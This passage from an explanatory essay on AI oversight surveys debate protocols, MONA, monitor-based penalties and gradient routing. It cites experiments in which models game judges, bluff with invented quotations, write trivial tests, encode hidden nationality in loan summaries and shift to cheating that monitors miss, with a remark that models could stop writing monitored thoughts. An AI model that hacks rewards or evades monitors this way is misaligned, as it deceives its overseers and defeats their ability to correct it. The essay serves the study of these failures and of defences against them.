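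Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let the honest debater express doubt without locating the error. In their protocol, a prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. Apart from a scaling factor, the prover earns

d × (v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and d is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high". The estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, a person's judgement determines v. In earlier rounds, v comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, which tests whether its estimates are consistent.

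In the example with primes, the estimator can treat exactly one of the ten claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% probability of being true, although the argument as a whole is certainly wrong. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero because it can't locate the error either.

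Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. For an honest prover to win, it must know the right answer to every subclaim it uses, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion with probability at most ρε, where ρ is small.

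Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates for the drug argument and a million for the ten-claim argument.

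The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but would exclude most long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean instead. The protocol is also limited in practice because the estimator's computation grows by a factor of eight with each extra subclaim per round. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in the original version of the theorem, caused by the way it defined stability.

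The theorem assumes that the person's answers in the last round are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle systematic human errors and debaters who hide information in their subclaims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that models could debate honestly and still include information in the transcript that they should not disclose.

### Experiments with weaker judges

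In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps when the judge is weaker than the model in training. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model in training played both debaters, writing a solution in one role and a critique of at most 150 words in the other. The judge voted eight times, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

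| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. As training continued without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the narrower gap, because developers who have no answer key would not know when to stop training.

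The debates themselves were less impressive. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver answer the critique then brought accuracy nearly back to the level of a normal judge with one critique. But against this weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations. The researchers do not fully understand why debate helped.

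In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much a critic helps a judge when neither has any training in debate. In their baseline, called consultancy, a model defends its own answer and nobody replies. They scored the judge with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater's solo success | Judge's solo success | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points |
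|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairs where debate failed, the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

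If the explanation is right, it limits how well debate can expose a solution that people cannot recognise. A critic of the bridge model might object that the rating depends on which crew made the recording, and the engineers could test that. If the objection depended on a property of steel that nobody knew how to measure, the engineers could not test it and would have to trust the critic. A critic also has to know of a problem to raise it, and in 1930 nobody knew that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer.

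### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, does not require anyone to detect a bad strategy. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each necessary to the hack but neither is enough alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action that maximises

rᵢ + expected value of (γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …),

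where r is the reward at each step and γ, which is at most 1, determines how much later rewards count. Training can therefore reinforce an early action because of a reward many steps later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA instead maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action aᵢ. The approval term rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

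Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The invented rewards below show how the two methods differ.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | What ordinary training reinforces when the model writes the tests | What MONA reinforces at that step |
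|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and thorough | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. An agent has an incentive to control a state if a chain of cause and effect runs from its action, through that state, to a reward used in training. When an ordinary agent chooses action aᵢ, it has an incentive to control the immediate state sᵢ and every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only sᵢ and the two rewards for that step. It gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, even one that nobody would detect. But it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

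The experimental results matched the theory. Farquhar and colleagues ran the test-writing task ten times with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Models given ordinary training earned more reward, but their code did worse on thorough held-out tests. Models trained by either method sometimes tried the hack, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In another task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, nationality influenced the decisions even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but with MONA it did not. The hack returned when approval was based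 on letting an unchanging copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, regardless of the actual outcome.

The third experiment used a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can score twice by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other in, and then pushing in the first. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports the results DeepMind released for neural networks trained on this task, along with his own trial in which approval was learned from examples.

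| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent did not hack, but it usually failed to do the task. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. His runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's, so they don't show whether learned approval would remain safe once the agent became competent.

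### What MONA leaves uncovered

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, such as flattering a user in one reply. It would not prevent the bridge model's shortcut either, because each rating is a single prediction with no later step to exploit. Developers can shorten the steps until an overseer can evaluate each one, but for a very capable agent the steps might have to be very short. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using scalable oversight alongside MONA to catch single-step hacks.

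MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for them, but an agent could still stumble on one whose first step happens to look good. A model might also acquire long-term aims in some other way. Richard Ngo made a related objection to short-sighted training in 2020, arguing that a model could learn to optimise for distant goals internally. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a strong enough "character" might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

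The overseer can also be wrong about where a step will lead, as the makers of chlorofluorocarbons were.

### Penalising only what a monitor catches

A simpler way to confine a model is to run a monitor during training and penalise whatever it flags. Farquhar and colleagues compare penalties from a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. If the monitor always misses one kind of hack, that kind still earns full reward while the others are penalised, so training favours it.

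*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the language model Qwen3-8B, which had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target. The model could cheat in three main ways, and the researchers' monitor always caught one of these but never the other two. Without penalties, the model cheated in most attempts, in the way the monitor could detect. When the researchers penalised the flagged attempts, that kind of cheating disappeared, but the model cheated in another way in about 26% of its attempts, and a developer who relied on this monitor would have concluded that it was honest. Larger or smaller penalties gave a similar result.

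Ward and colleagues' alternative uses the monitor to control where the model stores what it learns, and leaves the reward unchanged:

1. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
2. The model attempts the tasks with both sets active.
3. An attempt that the monitor flags changes only the forget set. Any other attempt changes both.
4. Alongside this, the retain set trains without the forget set on other programming problems where the model cannot cheat.
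5. After training, the researchers delete the forget set.

Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task where it could not cheat, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers let every attempt update both sets, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts after they deleted the forget set.

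Cheating that the monitor could see still earned full reward during training, so the model had little to gain from discovering other kinds. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, undetectable cheating occurred throughout training and deleting the forget set still reduced it. The forget set may have learned something common to both kinds of cheating, but Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is limited.

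They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of coding agents. The agents cheated in half of the recordings, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When the researchers told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model with the deleted forget set never did, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated in about 30%. Without that instruction, most of the methods they compared cheated in fewer than 5% of tasks, so the advantage was much less clear. They trained only one model per method.

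This approach can reduce an unintended solution that nobody has noticed, which a penalty cannot do. But it works only if the undetected solution shares something with hacks that the monitor catches, or if the flagged hacks are attractive enough that the model never explores further. The bridge model's reliance on repair habits probably shares little with an agent's attempts to cheat on a test. Ward and colleagues also knew all the main ways to cheat, so they could confirm that the approach worked. They deliberately chose tasks in which penalties backfire, used simple rules as monitors in reinforcement learning, and did not measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

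Results from Wong and colleagues suggest that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters as well as their number. In a coding task, artificial monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors, because no kind of hack escapes reliably. Real monitors make systematic errors, and their accuracy before training was a poor predictor of their performance during it. If developers penalise what a monitor reads in a model's chain of thought, the model could likewise learn to evade the monitor by no longer writing those thoughts down.

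### The price of staying within human understanding

MONA's assurance means giving up good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for a MONA agent to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, because the overseer would not have seen its value in advance. But they prove that MONA need not limit an agent to what its overseers could do themselves. If the approval measures how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent performs at least as well as that expert, and can do better by improving on the expert's choice at each step. Overseers can also approve a plan they could not have devised, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one.

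Developers have less reason to restrict a model when they can check its results. In Go or Lean, exact rules determine success, so restricting the model would sacrifice discoveries for almost no gain in safety. Physicists could check the optics program's design without having foreseen it, so requiring them to approve each step in advance would have risked losing a real discovery. The case for MONA is strongest when a bad result would look like a good one and the harm would be serious.

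Farquhar and colleagues do not think MONA's benefits justified its drawbacks for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did great harm. They expect that to change as systems become more capable, especially if models can copy themselves, and think MONA may then be necessary but not sufficient. They would consider using it earlier if developers could not tolerate even rare disguised failures of a safety property and did not trust their monitors.

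Their advice depended partly on agents being weak and having little at stake. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes that assumption harder to defend. But people could recognise the agents' plan once they read the record, so the attack supports better monitoring at least as much as it supports MONA.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could ask a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, to decide which steps to approve. A debate between AI systems could serve the same purpose. The agent could then learn any plan whose value the debaters could demonstrate to the overseer, which would recover some of the lost strategies. But the predictor may forecast the wrong thing. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward and recommend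 approval without telling the overseer why.
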